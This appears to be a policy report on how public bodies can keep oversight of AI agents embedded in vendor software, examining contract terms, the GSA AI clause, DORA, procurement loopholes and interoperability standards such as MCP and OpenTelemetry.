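The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had already put similar pressure on American agencies. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

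The State Department moved its in-house chatbot, StateChat, from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within days, according to a memo that Reuters saw. The department controlled the chatbot and could replace the model it ran on. But GPT-4.1 was nearly a year old, so the quick change probably reduced quality somewhat for users.

Military systems changed more slowly. Palantir's Maven, which helps select targets, reportedly ran Claude during the war on Iran that began the day after Trump's order (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The six-month period allowed this, so it does not prove that a faster change was impossible, but the length of the period suggests that the government expected replacing a model inside a complex system to take months.

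Microsoft's commercial customers kept Claude because the company's lawyers concluded that the Pentagon's decision affected only the Defense Department's use. If the lawyers had concluded otherwise, customers could not have overruled them. They would probably have lost the separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents, as happened to buyers that turned Claude off.

Buyers have started to ask about this risk. SAP's finance chief, Dominik Asam, said in October that export controls and European debates about sovereignty were shaping what customers required, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026). SAP offers more than 70 models in Joule Studio, its tool for building agents. Having that many models helps only if the buyer has tested its agents on another provider's model, since one order can affect several models from the same company.

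Keeping a tested substitute for each of the 40 agents would cost the council about £60,000 per round of testing, at £10 for each of 6,000 answers. The council could limit this to the agents whose failure would hurt people quickly. Testing a substitute for the housing agent alone would cost £1,500, and the same again whenever either model changed.

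## Contract terms that preserve oversight, and those that do not

The contract mostly determines what a buyer may demand from an embedded agent's vendor. Few buyers write their own contracts, and most accept the vendor's standard terms when they buy the platform. Those terms, or newer ones, also govern any agent added to the platform later.

### What standard terms give the buyer

When a customer buys or renews a Microsoft online service, the terms are fixed until the subscription ends. Microsoft may still attach new terms to features it adds during the subscription, and it may make "commercially reasonable changes" to any service. It can give notice on a web page, and the notice counts from the day the page appears, even if the customer has not read it.

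Microsoft's data protection addendum lets customers decline a new feature if it comes with materially worse data terms, and keep everything they already had (Microsoft (2025)). But this right does not cover worse liability terms or a new model in a feature the council already uses.

The terms also change often. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists 23 dated updates between 18 November 2025 and 15 November 2026. Four of them changed the rules on responsible use of AI, though Microsoft called two of those minor. Some updates help buyers. On 1 November 2026, for example, Microsoft gave Agent 365 the contractual status of a core online service. The list may be incomplete. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), from the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, found that several changes in June went unannounced, including the loss of a copyright designation for Copilot Studio. A buyer should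 therefore save a dated copy of the terms when it signs.

#### New model providers

A model provider that handles customers' data on the vendor's behalf is a subprocessor in data protection law. Microsoft used to give six months' notice of most new subprocessors, but since 22 May 2026 it has had to give only 30 days for those that support AI, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). Customers can keep a new AI subprocessor switched off until at least six months after the notice, but those that miss the notice get only 30 days before it can start handling their data.

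Microsoft has a reason for the change, since AI suppliers and models change faster than older software. But a customer that objects permanently can only cancel the affected product. There is no penalty for doing so, but if the product belongs to a suite, the customer may have to cancel the whole suite. The council would then face its £1.5 million switching cost to avoid one model provider.

The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse spent three years negotiating with Microsoft over seven deficiencies in the company's data terms, including too little warning of new subprocessors. Microsoft committed to six months' notice for most new subprocessors, and the commissioner accepted the result in November 2025. About six months later, Microsoft shortened the notice period for AI.

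#### Liability

Microsoft's terms treat a use as high-risk if a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. Ranking repairs could meet this definition, which is separate from the EU AI Act's, if the agent might mark a gas leak as routine. The customer bears the risk of any high-risk use. If someone sues, the customer must cover Microsoft's damages and legal costs, without a cap, even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently. The customer is also responsible for any agent it creates with Microsoft's tools, which probably includes the council's 40 agents.

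The council could recover far less from Microsoft. The Microsoft Customer Agreement, one of the company's standard contracts, limits a claim over a subscription to what the customer paid for the product in the previous 12 months. The limit for free products is $5,000. Microsoft could argue that an agent included at no charge is a free product, and the council would reply that it had paid for the suite. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* describes a similar imbalance as typical of AI contracts.

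Microsoft defends customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI products, provided they leave the safety filters on and meet other conditions. It can estimate that risk across all its customers, but it knows much less about what a particular council will do with a wrong ranking. That is a fair reason to limit Microsoft's liability, but it doesn't justify leaving the council's liability unlimited.

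#### Audits and tests

The clearest audit right in the Microsoft Customer Agreement belongs to Microsoft. On 30 days' notice, it may check whether a customer is complying with the agreement, and it may send an independent auditor. Customers get a weaker right under the data protection addendum. Microsoft first offers reports from its own auditors, and a customer that needs more must agree with Microsoft on the scope, timing and fees of an audit. That audit covers security and personal data, so it would not reveal whether the housing agent ranks tenants fairly.

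Ordinary customers are free to publish their own tests of Microsoft's services. A customer that sells a competing product must, on request, give Microsoft the information needed to repeat the tests and let it test that product in return. Customers must not deliberately evade an agent's built-in restrictions, so a council that wants to see whether a hostile message can trick its agent should get written permission.

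Oracle's standard cloud agreement has long barred customers from running or publishing benchmark and performance tests. Checking whether an agent pays invoices correctly is probably not a benchmark, but publishing a comparison with a rival's agent might be. An Oracle customer should ask for a written exemption for tests on its own cases.

Oracle and Salesforce have long promised not to materially reduce what their services do during a subscription, which is firmer than Microsoft's wording. However, a service can keep all its functions while its agent gets worse at understanding broken English.

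#### Data and export

Microsoft promises not to train generative foundation models on customers' data unless they instruct it to. The promise does not mention smaller models, such as one that ranks search results, and the addendum lets Microsoft process data to improve a product's quality. A buyer that has spent two years correcting an agent should ask whether the promise covers models trained on those corrections.

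Microsoft gives customers 90 days after a subscription ends to extract their data from a disabled account. Oracle's standard period has been 60 days and Salesforce's 30. Of the three, only Microsoft's would cover the three months when the council plans to run two products.

#### Evidence from many contracts

TermScout, a company that rates the fairness of contracts, found that only 17% of the AI vendor contracts it examined guaranteed that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for online software generally (Law Journal Newsletters, 2025). Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports from the same data that 92% of AI contracts claimed more rights over customers' data than the service needed, compared with a market average of 63%.

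The 92% may overstate how many vendors intend to train on customers' data. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* notes that clauses written before generative AI that allow a vendor to "improve" its product can extend to AI training. Many other contracts do not mention AI. TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet)* explains that silence on training is hard to score because it could favour either side. The figures also cover AI vendors in general, so they give only a rough idea of the terms for embedded agents.

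A vendor can promise things it controls, such as keeping logs, naming the model version and giving notice before changing it. Vendors argue that they cannot guarantee the output of a probabilistic system. That is a good reason not to promise that every answer will be right, but it does not prevent them from making these other commitments.

### How agents bypass procurement

A council can acquire an embedded agent without going through its normal purchasing process when the vendor adds it as a free feature or a reseller includes it in the next order. Resellers cannot change the vendor's terms, so a council that buys through one may never speak to anyone who can change them. EU procurement law requires a new tender when a contract changes substantially, but a free feature leaves the price unchanged, so the council may not think to ask whether the law applies.

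*AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), which draws on conversations with officials, found several recurring loopholes. One product that nobody had regarded as AI turned out to include an AI component that could affect decisions on claims. The review was already over, and the process had no step for repeating it. Elsewhere, a city ran a parking study in a neighbourhood with a history of heavy policing. The pilot covered a single square, so its cost fell below the threshold for a full review.

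Procurement rules also do not cover AI that a government designs in-house. If the council configures an agent on a vendor's platform, it could treat the platform as an old purchase and the agent as its own work, and so review neither.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) describes interviews with U.S. city employees. Cities sometimes skipped competitive bidding or negotiation when buying AI. Employees could use a government purchasing card for anything below a set amount, and in many cities these purchases never reached the procurement department.

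Some cities had stricter rules. One required every employee to request an IT review before buying software, but that rule would not cover an agent that comes at no charge. Another reviewed anything that involved a vendor, including gifts, because even a donation comes with a contract. That rule comes closer to covering such an agent, provided someone notices it has been added. The council could require a review before anyone turns on an agent. If an agent is on by default, administrators would have to turn it off until the review is done.

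These interviews show how AI goes unreviewed, but not how often. Both studies date from 2024, before vendors began adding agents to so many existing products, so the gap is probably larger now.

### Clauses written for public buyers

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, has closed part of this gap. A 2022 US statute excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, from its definition of AI systems. The White House budget office used the same definition in memorandum M-25-22, its 2025 guidance on buying AI, and so did GSA's first draft of a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The second draft, from June 2026, stated the exemption outright, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The exemption could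 have excluded agents in office suites, where many agencies get their agents.

The General Services Administration's (GSA) final AI contract clause covers agentic systems and document or productivity tools that use a large language model, if the model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that applies before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA can still rescind the clause or change it in the formal rulemaking due to follow.

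The clause gives agencies several powers that standard terms lack:

- The government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses.
- It may suspend use of the model at any time.
- The contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the output worse or more biased, or weakens safeguards.
- The contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.
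- The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept with a click.
- If the government terminates an order because the contractor broke the terms, the contractor can owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of that order.

The seven-day notice can limit the damage from a bad update but does not give the agency time to test the update beforehand. The June draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model and to give the agency access to the successor during that time for evaluation. Any buyer can use that wording in its own contract.

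A contract omits the clause if the agency neither needs nor uses the product's language model and gives it no government data. An agency that buys an office suite may assume this exception applies, and its staff may then start using a free AI agent, so agencies have reason to keep the clause in every contract for such software. Agencies that signed a three-year agreement before October may have to wait for renewal to get the clause, unless their contracting officer adds it sooner.

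#### Objections to the GSA clause

A seller can promise only what its suppliers let it deliver. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a law firm's comment on the first draft, describes a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under that draft, the company would have had to vouch for its model provider, even though it used the model under click-through terms it could not negotiate. The final clause applies to fewer subcontractors and asks the main contractor to make its best efforts to vet them. But a company that size still cannot negotiate with Anthropic the way Microsoft can, so rules that strengthen buyers could help the largest platforms against smaller rivals.

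Some groups also worry about what the government will test for. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most of that language from the clause but kept a right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final text leaves an administration less room to pressure vendors than the drafts did. A council that tests its agent on named repair cases largely avoids this problem, because the vendor can see what counts as a wrong answer.

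#### Model clauses elsewhere

M-25-22 directs federal agencies to avoid depending on one vendor by seeking transparent prices and portable data and models. It also directs them to prohibit vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent. Its exemption for common commercial products limits its effect on embedded agents.

A network of European public buyers published updated model clauses in 2025, with a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The full version covers documentation, logging, human oversight and audits. The clauses are voluntary and leave payment and liability to the main contract. A council that attached them to a standard agreement without adding a penalty would have more rights but little means of enforcing them.

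In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that San José started in 2023, offers a template vendor agreement and a standard fact sheet on which vendors describe their AI systems. A small city can use these documents instead of drafting its own. The vendor still has to agree to them, and a city can get that agreement more easily in a tender than after an agent has appeared in software it already uses.

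#### What DORA requires of banks

Banks in the EU have stronger terms because the law prescribes them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and Article 30 lists what a financial institution's contracts for IT services must contain. Each contract must describe the service, state where the vendor processes data, and set out service levels, help with incidents, termination rights and the return of data in an accessible format.

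Contracts for services that support a critical or important function must also give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. They must provide for a transition period in which the vendor keeps the service running while the bank moves to a replacement. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance, which lets vendors offer certificates instead.

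Large cloud vendors now publish standard contract addenda to meet DORA's requirements. A single bank would struggle to get these terms on its own, but DORA requires them in every EU bank's contracts, so a vendor that refused them would risk losing all its European banking business.

Article 30 suits outages and cyberattacks better than changes in an agent's behaviour. Vendors must report developments that could materially affect their ability to provide the service, but a vendor could argue that this does not cover a new model that judges loan applications differently. The stronger rights depend on the bank recognising that the agent supports a critical function, and the bank may never have classified an agent that came free with its banking platform.

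### The terms one by one

| Term | Power it protects | How it fails | What backs it | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log access at no extra charge | Audit | The vendor deletes records early or leaves out steps | Usually nothing, unless the contract sets a refund | Microsoft widened its standard logs in 2023 under government pressure |
| Right to test and publish | Audit | The vendor bans benchmarks, or the buyer lacks staff | Publicity; suspension under the GSA clause | University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model and published the results |
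| Inspection by an independent auditor | Audit | The vendor negotiates the scope or offers a certificate | The bank's supervisor, under DORA | European financial firms have audited cloud vendors jointly |
| Notice and delay of model changes | Configure | The buyer gets notice but no right to delay | Usually nothing | Microsoft kept GPT-4o longer for a US government cloud |
| Turning the agent off without losing the platform | Configure | The buyer keeps paying, or other features stop too | The buyer can act alone | The GSA clause lets agencies suspend a model |
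| Separate pricing | Switch | The discount for going without the agent is tiny | Fines, where a regulator has made the price gap binding | The EU obtained it for Teams, but not for Copilot |
| Export of agent settings | Switch | The contract covers documents but not instructions or memory | The EU Data Act, for customers in the EU | No public example |
| Exit help | Switch | The period is too short, or the vendor charges high fees | DORA for banks; the Data Act more widely | DORA requires it for critical functions |
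| Incident notice | Audit | It covers security breaches but not wrong answers | Data protection fines, for breaches of personal data | Microsoft promises 72 hours for security incidents |
| Liability | All three, by giving the vendor a reason to cooperate | Low caps, exclusions and difficulty of proof | The courts | GSA can recover decommissioning costs up to its cap |

American hospitals have legal support for the second term. Since 2020, federal rules have largely prohibited makers of certified patient record software from stopping customers from discussing its usability, its security and their experience of using it. A hospital can warn others about such software even if its contract originally prohibited it from doing so.

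The most useful terms let the buyer act without the vendor's help. The council can run its own tests, copy its logs and turn off an agent on the day it finds a fault, but an inspection takes months to arrange and a liability claim may take years.

A right is also worth little if using it costs more than the fault does. Suppose the housing agent's errors cost the council £50,000 a year in repeat visits and complaints. The council would not spend £1.5 million to cancel the suite, or £520,000 to replace all its agents, just to stop those errors. The vendor knows this, so neither right puts much pressure on it.

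Turning off only the housing agent is more realistic, but the council would then need people to sort the requests. Suppose its agent licences cost £80,000 a month and the contract divides this equally among the 40 agents. Turning one off would save £2,000 a month, while two officers to sort requests would cost about £7,500. A refund of four times the agent's price would cover the officers and cost the vendor £8,000 for every month it failed to fix the fault.

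Such a refund should be automatic, because the burden of imposing sanctions helped deter the managers in Girth's survey from using them. If the council can deduct the amount from its next payment, a vendor that objects has to raise the dispute.

### What a small buyer can get, and when

A small buyer will rarely persuade a large vendor to rewrite its standard terms. It can start with the rights it already has by law, including the right under EU and UK data protection law to audit how a vendor handles personal data. It can also ask for written answers that take the vendor little effort, such as which agents are switched on by default, how long it keeps each log and whether the buyer may publish its own tests. If a salesperson has promised any of this, the buyer should have the promise added to the contract.

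Free templates can reduce the legal work. Business Law Today (2024) recommends terms for buyers on data ownership, data security, the vendor's guarantees, indemnities, bias and liability. Buyers would need to add terms on model changes, agent settings and help with leaving the vendor, which the list omits.

A buyer's bargaining power is greatest before it signs. Suppose the right to test new models alongside old ones is worth £30,000 a year to the council. While it is still choosing a suite, the council can pick a rival that offers this right. At renewal, it cannot credibly threaten to leave over the issue, because leaving would cost £1.5 million. In the middle of a three-year agreement, it has even less leverage.

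An upgrade gives the council another chance to negotiate. Copilot licences for all 4,000 staff would bring Microsoft $1.44 million a year at list price, and the council can refuse them without moving any files. It could make the purchase conditional on better terms for all its agents, including the free ones. This works only while the vendor wants the sale, so the council should settle the terms before staff come to depend on a trial.

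Buying in stages would preserve some of this bargaining power. Microsoft's customers generally cannot reduce the number of users during a subscription, so if the council bought 4,000 licences and then turned Copilot off, it would keep paying until the term ended. Starting with 400 licences, at $144,000 a year, would give Microsoft more reason to repair faults quickly, because it would still have 3,600 to sell.

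The renewal date also determines which version of the terms applies. A customer that renewed for three years in April 2026 could argue that it keeps the six months' notice of AI subprocessors until 2029, because the addendum fixes the terms for the length of the subscription. A customer that renewed in June would get 30 days' notice. A buyer should therefore check the latest changes to the terms before it picks a renewal date.

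Microsoft's government subscriptions renew automatically only if the customer chooses that option. A council that needs more time to negotiate can usually continue month by month. For certain products, Microsoft may charge its published monthly price plus 3%, so the council should weigh the extra cost, including any lost discount, against the terms it hopes to win.

### A weak clause and a strong one

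A vendor might offer the council this clause on model changes:

> The Supplier will use reasonable efforts to inform the Customer of significant changes to its AI features and will publish current documentation on its website.

The vendor decides which changes are significant and how much effort is reasonable, so it could comply fully with the clause while the housing agent got worse. The council gets no time to test a change and no right to delay it, and the clause sets no penalty if the vendor gives no notice.

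A stronger clause would give the council something to do with the notice:

> The Supplier will give the Customer 60 days' written notice before changing the model or core instructions of any Agent in Schedule 1. During that time the Customer may test both versions on its own cases and publish the results. If the new version gets at least 5% more of those cases wrong, the Customer may keep the old version for another 90 days or turn the Agent off. While the Agent is off, the Customer may deduct four times its monthly price, as listed in Schedule 1, from each payment. The Supplier may make urgent security fixes without notice but must report them within three days.

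The schedule names the agents, so the vendor cannot argue that a free feature falls outside the clause. It also lists a price for each agent, which the council needs to calculate the deduction. The exception for security fixes addresses the vendor's best objection to delays.

The phrase "at least 5% more" needs a definition, because the parties could read it as 5% of the previous number of errors or as five percentage points. On a test of 150 cases, an increase of five points means at least eight more wrong answers. An agent can also score differently on two runs without any change to the model. If its true accuracy stayed at 90%, the second run would still have at least eight more wrong answers than the first up to about 7% of the time. The vendor could fairly insist that the council run each case several times and average the results.

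An overall limit could still miss the fault that worries the council most. If only eight of the 150 test requests were in broken English, the agent could start failing seven of them without reaching the limit. The schedule should therefore set a separate limit for requests in broken English and include enough of them to measure any change.

The vendor may reply that it cannot keep the old version for another 90 days because the model provider is retiring it. The council could give up that extension and keep the deduction, which the vendor can honour whatever its model provider does.

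## Technical standards and what they make visible or portable

A council that has won the right to connect a rival's agent or export its logs still needs connections and file formats that both vendors' products support. Five kinds of technical standard now partly meet this need.

| Standard | What it fixes | Who governs it | Power it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How an agent connects to tools and data | Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | Switch |
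| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How one agent hands work to another | Linux Foundation | Switch |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI | What to call the entries in an agent's logs | Cloud Native Computing Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation | Audit |
| Identity standards such as OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE | How an agent proves what it is and what it may do | Several bodies | Configure and audit |
| Agent definition formats | How to write down an agent's instructions, tools and limits | No common body | Configure and switch |

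The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, many of them paid for by the companies that use them.

### Connecting agents to tools and to each other

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to replace custom connections between AI products and other systems. If five agent products each had to work with eight office systems, developers might need to build 40 separate connections. With a common protocol, they add MCP support once to each product and each system, for a total of 13 implementations.

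In December 2025, Anthropic founded the Agentic AI Foundation with contributions from Block and OpenAI, and handed MCP over to it. The foundation has since announced 97 new members. According to mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026*, the foundation's legal structure now covers the specification, but Anthropic says MCP's governance model did not change.

The protocol's largest revision came out in July 2026. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes two changes that help buyers. An institution can use its own login system to control which MCP servers (the programs that offer tools to agents) its staff and agents may use. The project must also now wait at least twelve months between deciding to retire a feature and removing it. That is far longer than the 30 days Microsoft allowed for testing a new model, but it applies only to the protocol, so a vendor can still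 remove a tool from its own server whenever its contract allows.

Google released the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task and follow the progress. Neither agent has to reveal its tools, memory or instructions to the other. The protocol makes it easier to combine products from different vendors, but a council that wanted to know why the second agent had refused a task would need logs from that agent's vendor.

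### One request through MCP

Suppose the council keeps its housing platform but buys a rival's agent to rank repairs. A tenant reports a broken boiler, and the agent handles the request in four steps:

1. The agent's software asks the platform's MCP server which tools it offers. The server returns a list with a name, a description and the required inputs for each.
2. The model picks the tool that looks up tenants. The software sends the tenant's number, along with a token that proves it has access.
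3. The server checks the token, queries the housing database and returns the tenant's age.
4. The software calls a second tool, which writes the ranking into the database.

| Question | What MCP settles | What the vendor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools are there? | The format of the list | Whether looking up tenants and writing rankings are on it |
| Which data come back? | The format of the answer | Which fields and how many records |
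| Who may connect? | How the agent presents its token | Which agents to accept, and which licence the customer needs |
| How often? | Nothing | The limit on requests |
| At what price? | Nothing | A flat fee, a charge per call or no charge |
| Who sees a record of it? | Nothing | Whether to keep a log and show it to the buyer |

The price can depend on how well the agent works. If the council handles 60,000 repair requests a year and the vendor charges 5p per call, an agent that makes two calls per request costs £6,000 a year in call charges. An agent that needs ten calls because it tries the wrong tools first costs £30,000. The vendor's own agent may make just as many calls without the vendor billing the council for them.

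SAP's MCP Gateway works in much the same way. The customer registers an agent and subscribes it to a server, which gives the agent credentials for that server only. The gateway checks the login, limits traffic and inspects the content, then translates each request into a form that SAP's older interfaces accept. SAP also plans a feature for selling MCP tools, so it could easily add a charge per tool to this design.

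Vendors that support the same protocols can offer very different access. In April 2026 Salesforce announced more than 60 MCP tools that work with any compatible agent, according to Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't*. SAP's chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, told Techzine that outside agents could reach SAP's software only by using A2A to call Joule. SAP's customer briefing at the end of May also listed the MCP Gateway, but SAP's *Innovation News Guide 2026* describes secure calls from outside agents to Joule's agents as a future improvement. Customers would need to ask SAP which routes work today.

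Slack announced support for MCP in the same post as the terms that restricted outside AI companies. National Law Review reports that Glean said those terms let it get Slack data only one query at a time. Microsoft's Work IQ servers also used MCP but still required a Copilot licence.

Speakers on a panel about American agent standards said open standards prevent vendor lock-in and compared agent protocols to TCP/IP and HTTPS, which carry internet traffic, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Those protocols let anyone build a website or a browser, but HTTPS works equally well on free and paywalled sites and doesn't give anyone a right to the contents of either.

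### Logs

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for records of how software runs. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of model calls, tool calls and details such as the model requested, the model that answered and the amount of text processed. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, and Microsoft's developer kit for Agent 365 produce records in this format.

Shared names for log fields would help most when a request passes between vendors, because an investigator could search for the same fields in both logs. If both products also passed on the request's identifier, the investigator could follow the request from start to finish.

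OpenTelemetry's AI conventions do not require a vendor to record every step, keep the records for six months or show them to the buyer. The text of prompts and answers is optional because it may contain private information. A log could therefore follow the conventions and record that the agent called a model at 10:14, but omit a tenant's message. The conventions were still labelled as under development in 2025, so a buyer that builds reports on them should expect some field names to change.

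### Agent identity

Many people share their passwords with agents, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If a housing officer does this and the ranking changes, the log lists the officer's name, so nobody can tell from it whether the officer or the agent made the change. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

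Existing standards can do much to limit what agents can access and to identify them. OAuth 2.0 lets a person grant an agent limited access without handing over a password, and SPIFFE gives running software an identity that other systems can verify. Newer specifications address harder cases. Transaction Tokens, for example, aims to carry the original permission along a chain of agents and narrow it at each step. A parts-ordering agent could then buy a boiler valve for one address but not open the tenant's medical notes.

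The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the systems used for detailed control of agents' access are still maturing. A standard also can't correct access rights that the buyer has set too broadly.

#### Where NIST's work stands

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, helps industry write standards, supports open protocols and funds research. NIST plans to produce voluntary guidelines, which vendors will have to follow only if a contract or another rule requires it.

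NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, opened its work on identity the same month with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which it asked basic questions such as how an organisation should identify its agents and which standards might need to change. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which also describes a planned project to demonstrate solutions.

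By mid-November NCCoE had published a summary of the responses but was still taking comments and had not yet drafted a project description, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", NCCoE's current term for AI). NIST had also started a blog series, whose second post was *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Buyers therefore have NIST's advice on existing identity standards, but no finished agent standard that they can require vendors to meet.

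The project's first phase will also exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. A council would need other guidance on, say, an agent that a tenant uses to file repair requests.

### A common format for agents

Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* that no widely adopted standard defines an agent in a form that a buyer can move and audit. The researchers, who work at the social media company Snap, propose one called AgenticFormat. It puts the agent's definition in a structured text file, separate from the software that runs it.

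Their example is an agent that reviews computer code. Its file names the model, contains the instructions, and specifies the input the agent needs and the output it must produce. It also caps the text the agent may process at 50,000 tokens (word fragments) and allows it two tools, one to read code changes and one to post comments. A reviewer could compare two versions of the file line by line and see if someone had added a third tool, so the file would help a buyer audit and configure its agents as well as move them.

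Moving most real agents from Salesforce to HubSpot, a rival customer database, would take more than changing the MCP connection in the file, which is the only change Cao and colleagues say is needed. HubSpot's tools may have different names, require different inputs and return different fields, and the council would have to retest the agent anyway. The new vendor might not offer the same model. The file might also contain the rules for the agent's memory but not two years of officers' corrections.

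Oracle published a similar format, Open Agent Specification, in 2025. Customers of its finance system should ask whether they can export that system's agents to this format. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts AGENTS.md, a simpler convention for giving instructions to coding agents. MCP's roadmap for 2026 includes a working group on audit and on moving configurations between products. Standards for moving agents between products have developed more slowly than standards for connecting agents to outside tools. One likely reason is that a platform vendor gains customers when outside tools work with its agents but may lose them if they can move those agents to another platform.

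### Standards for managing and buying AI

Process standards set out how an organisation should work but don't specify what technology it must use. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has to set an AI policy, assess AI risks and assign responsibility for them, assess effects on people, and audit itself regularly. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects including event logs and relations with suppliers and customers. The company must say which it applies and justify leaving out the rest. Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and Microsoft have obtained certificates for some of their AI services.

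There is no good evidence yet that certification makes AI systems safer or more accurate. Research on ISO 14001, an older environmental standard, gives some reason for hope. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones cut their pollution more than others did, after allowing for earlier emissions. But regulators already required those facilities to report their emissions. Nobody collects comparable figures on how often embedded agents make mistakes, so a vendor's customers would find it harder to notice if the certified process had little effect.

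In 2025 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 3119, a standard that sets out steps for public bodies buying AI: defining the problem, preparing the tender, evaluating the vendor and the product, negotiating the contract, and monitoring performance afterwards. A council that followed it would know what its housing agent should achieve before comparing prices, and would have a plan for checking the results.

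The standard is voluntary and too new for anyone to have measured its effect. Its main weakness for embedded agents is that it starts with a purchase, so an agent that arrives in an update bypasses it.

### Document formats

The long contest over office document formats shows how little an approved standard can change by itself. OpenDocument Format (ODF), an open format for text, spreadsheets and slides, became an international standard in 2006. Massachusetts had decided in 2005 that its agencies would use it from 2007. Microsoft, whose files were then hard for other programs to read accurately, promoted its own format, Office Open XML (OOXML).

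Massachusetts accepted OOXML as well in 2007, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved it in 2008. The specification was about 6,000 pages long and had two versions, a strict one and a transitional one that preserved features of older Microsoft files. Office continued to save files in the transitional version by default. Rivals therefore had to reproduce what Office did in practice as well as follow the standard.

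In 2014 the British government chose the OpenDocument Format (ODF) for editable documents shared by its departments. Microsoft Office had supported ODF since 2009, so departments could comply without leaving Microsoft. In 2022 Microsoft still dominated the market for office suites. ODF helped some buyers, since Schleswig-Holstein could hardly have moved to LibreOffice without a dependable format for its files. But Munich had used ODF too, and its staff still had trouble exchanging documents with organisations that used Microsoft's formats.

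### Health records

American health care had a standard and a legal duty to share data. In 2014, the standards body HL7 published the first trial version of FHIR, a format and interface for exchanging health records. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibited "information blocking", or unreasonably interfering with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. A record vendor can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

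Regulations issued in 2020 required vendors of certified health record software to offer a FHIR interface by the end of 2022. They also settled what a protocol leaves open by naming the data the interface must provide, limiting the fees vendors could charge, and requiring vendors to publish their terms and treat competing apps alike. Vendors had a strong reason to comply, because hospitals without certified software risk lower Medicare payments. By 2022 roughly two-thirds of hospitals were using FHIR to let patients see their records through apps, according to federal survey data.

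The legal duty protected nursing homes' access to their records in a dispute that did not depend on the FHIR standard. Real Time Medical Systems used automated software to collect the records from the homes' record vendor, PointClickCare. PointClickCare began blocking the software with unsolvable image puzzles, saying that automated traffic slowed its system and created security risks, much as SAP says of outside agents. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order against the blocking, after finding that PointClickCare probably could not justify it under the exceptions in the rules.

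In a survey taken before the US rules against information blocking applied, Everson, Patel and Adler-Milstein (2021) found that 55% of organisations that exchange health data said health-record vendors blocked information at least sometimes. Enforcement of the rules has been weak. By September 2025, when the US health department promised a crackdown, it had not announced any fines against vendors.

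The required interface also covers only reading records. A hospital's own agent could use it to find an overdue vaccination but would need the vendor's cooperation to write an order into the record. Easier access did not make hospitals leave Epic, the largest vendor. KLAS Research, which tracks the market, put Epic's share of acute care hospitals at about 36% in 2022 and 42% in 2024.

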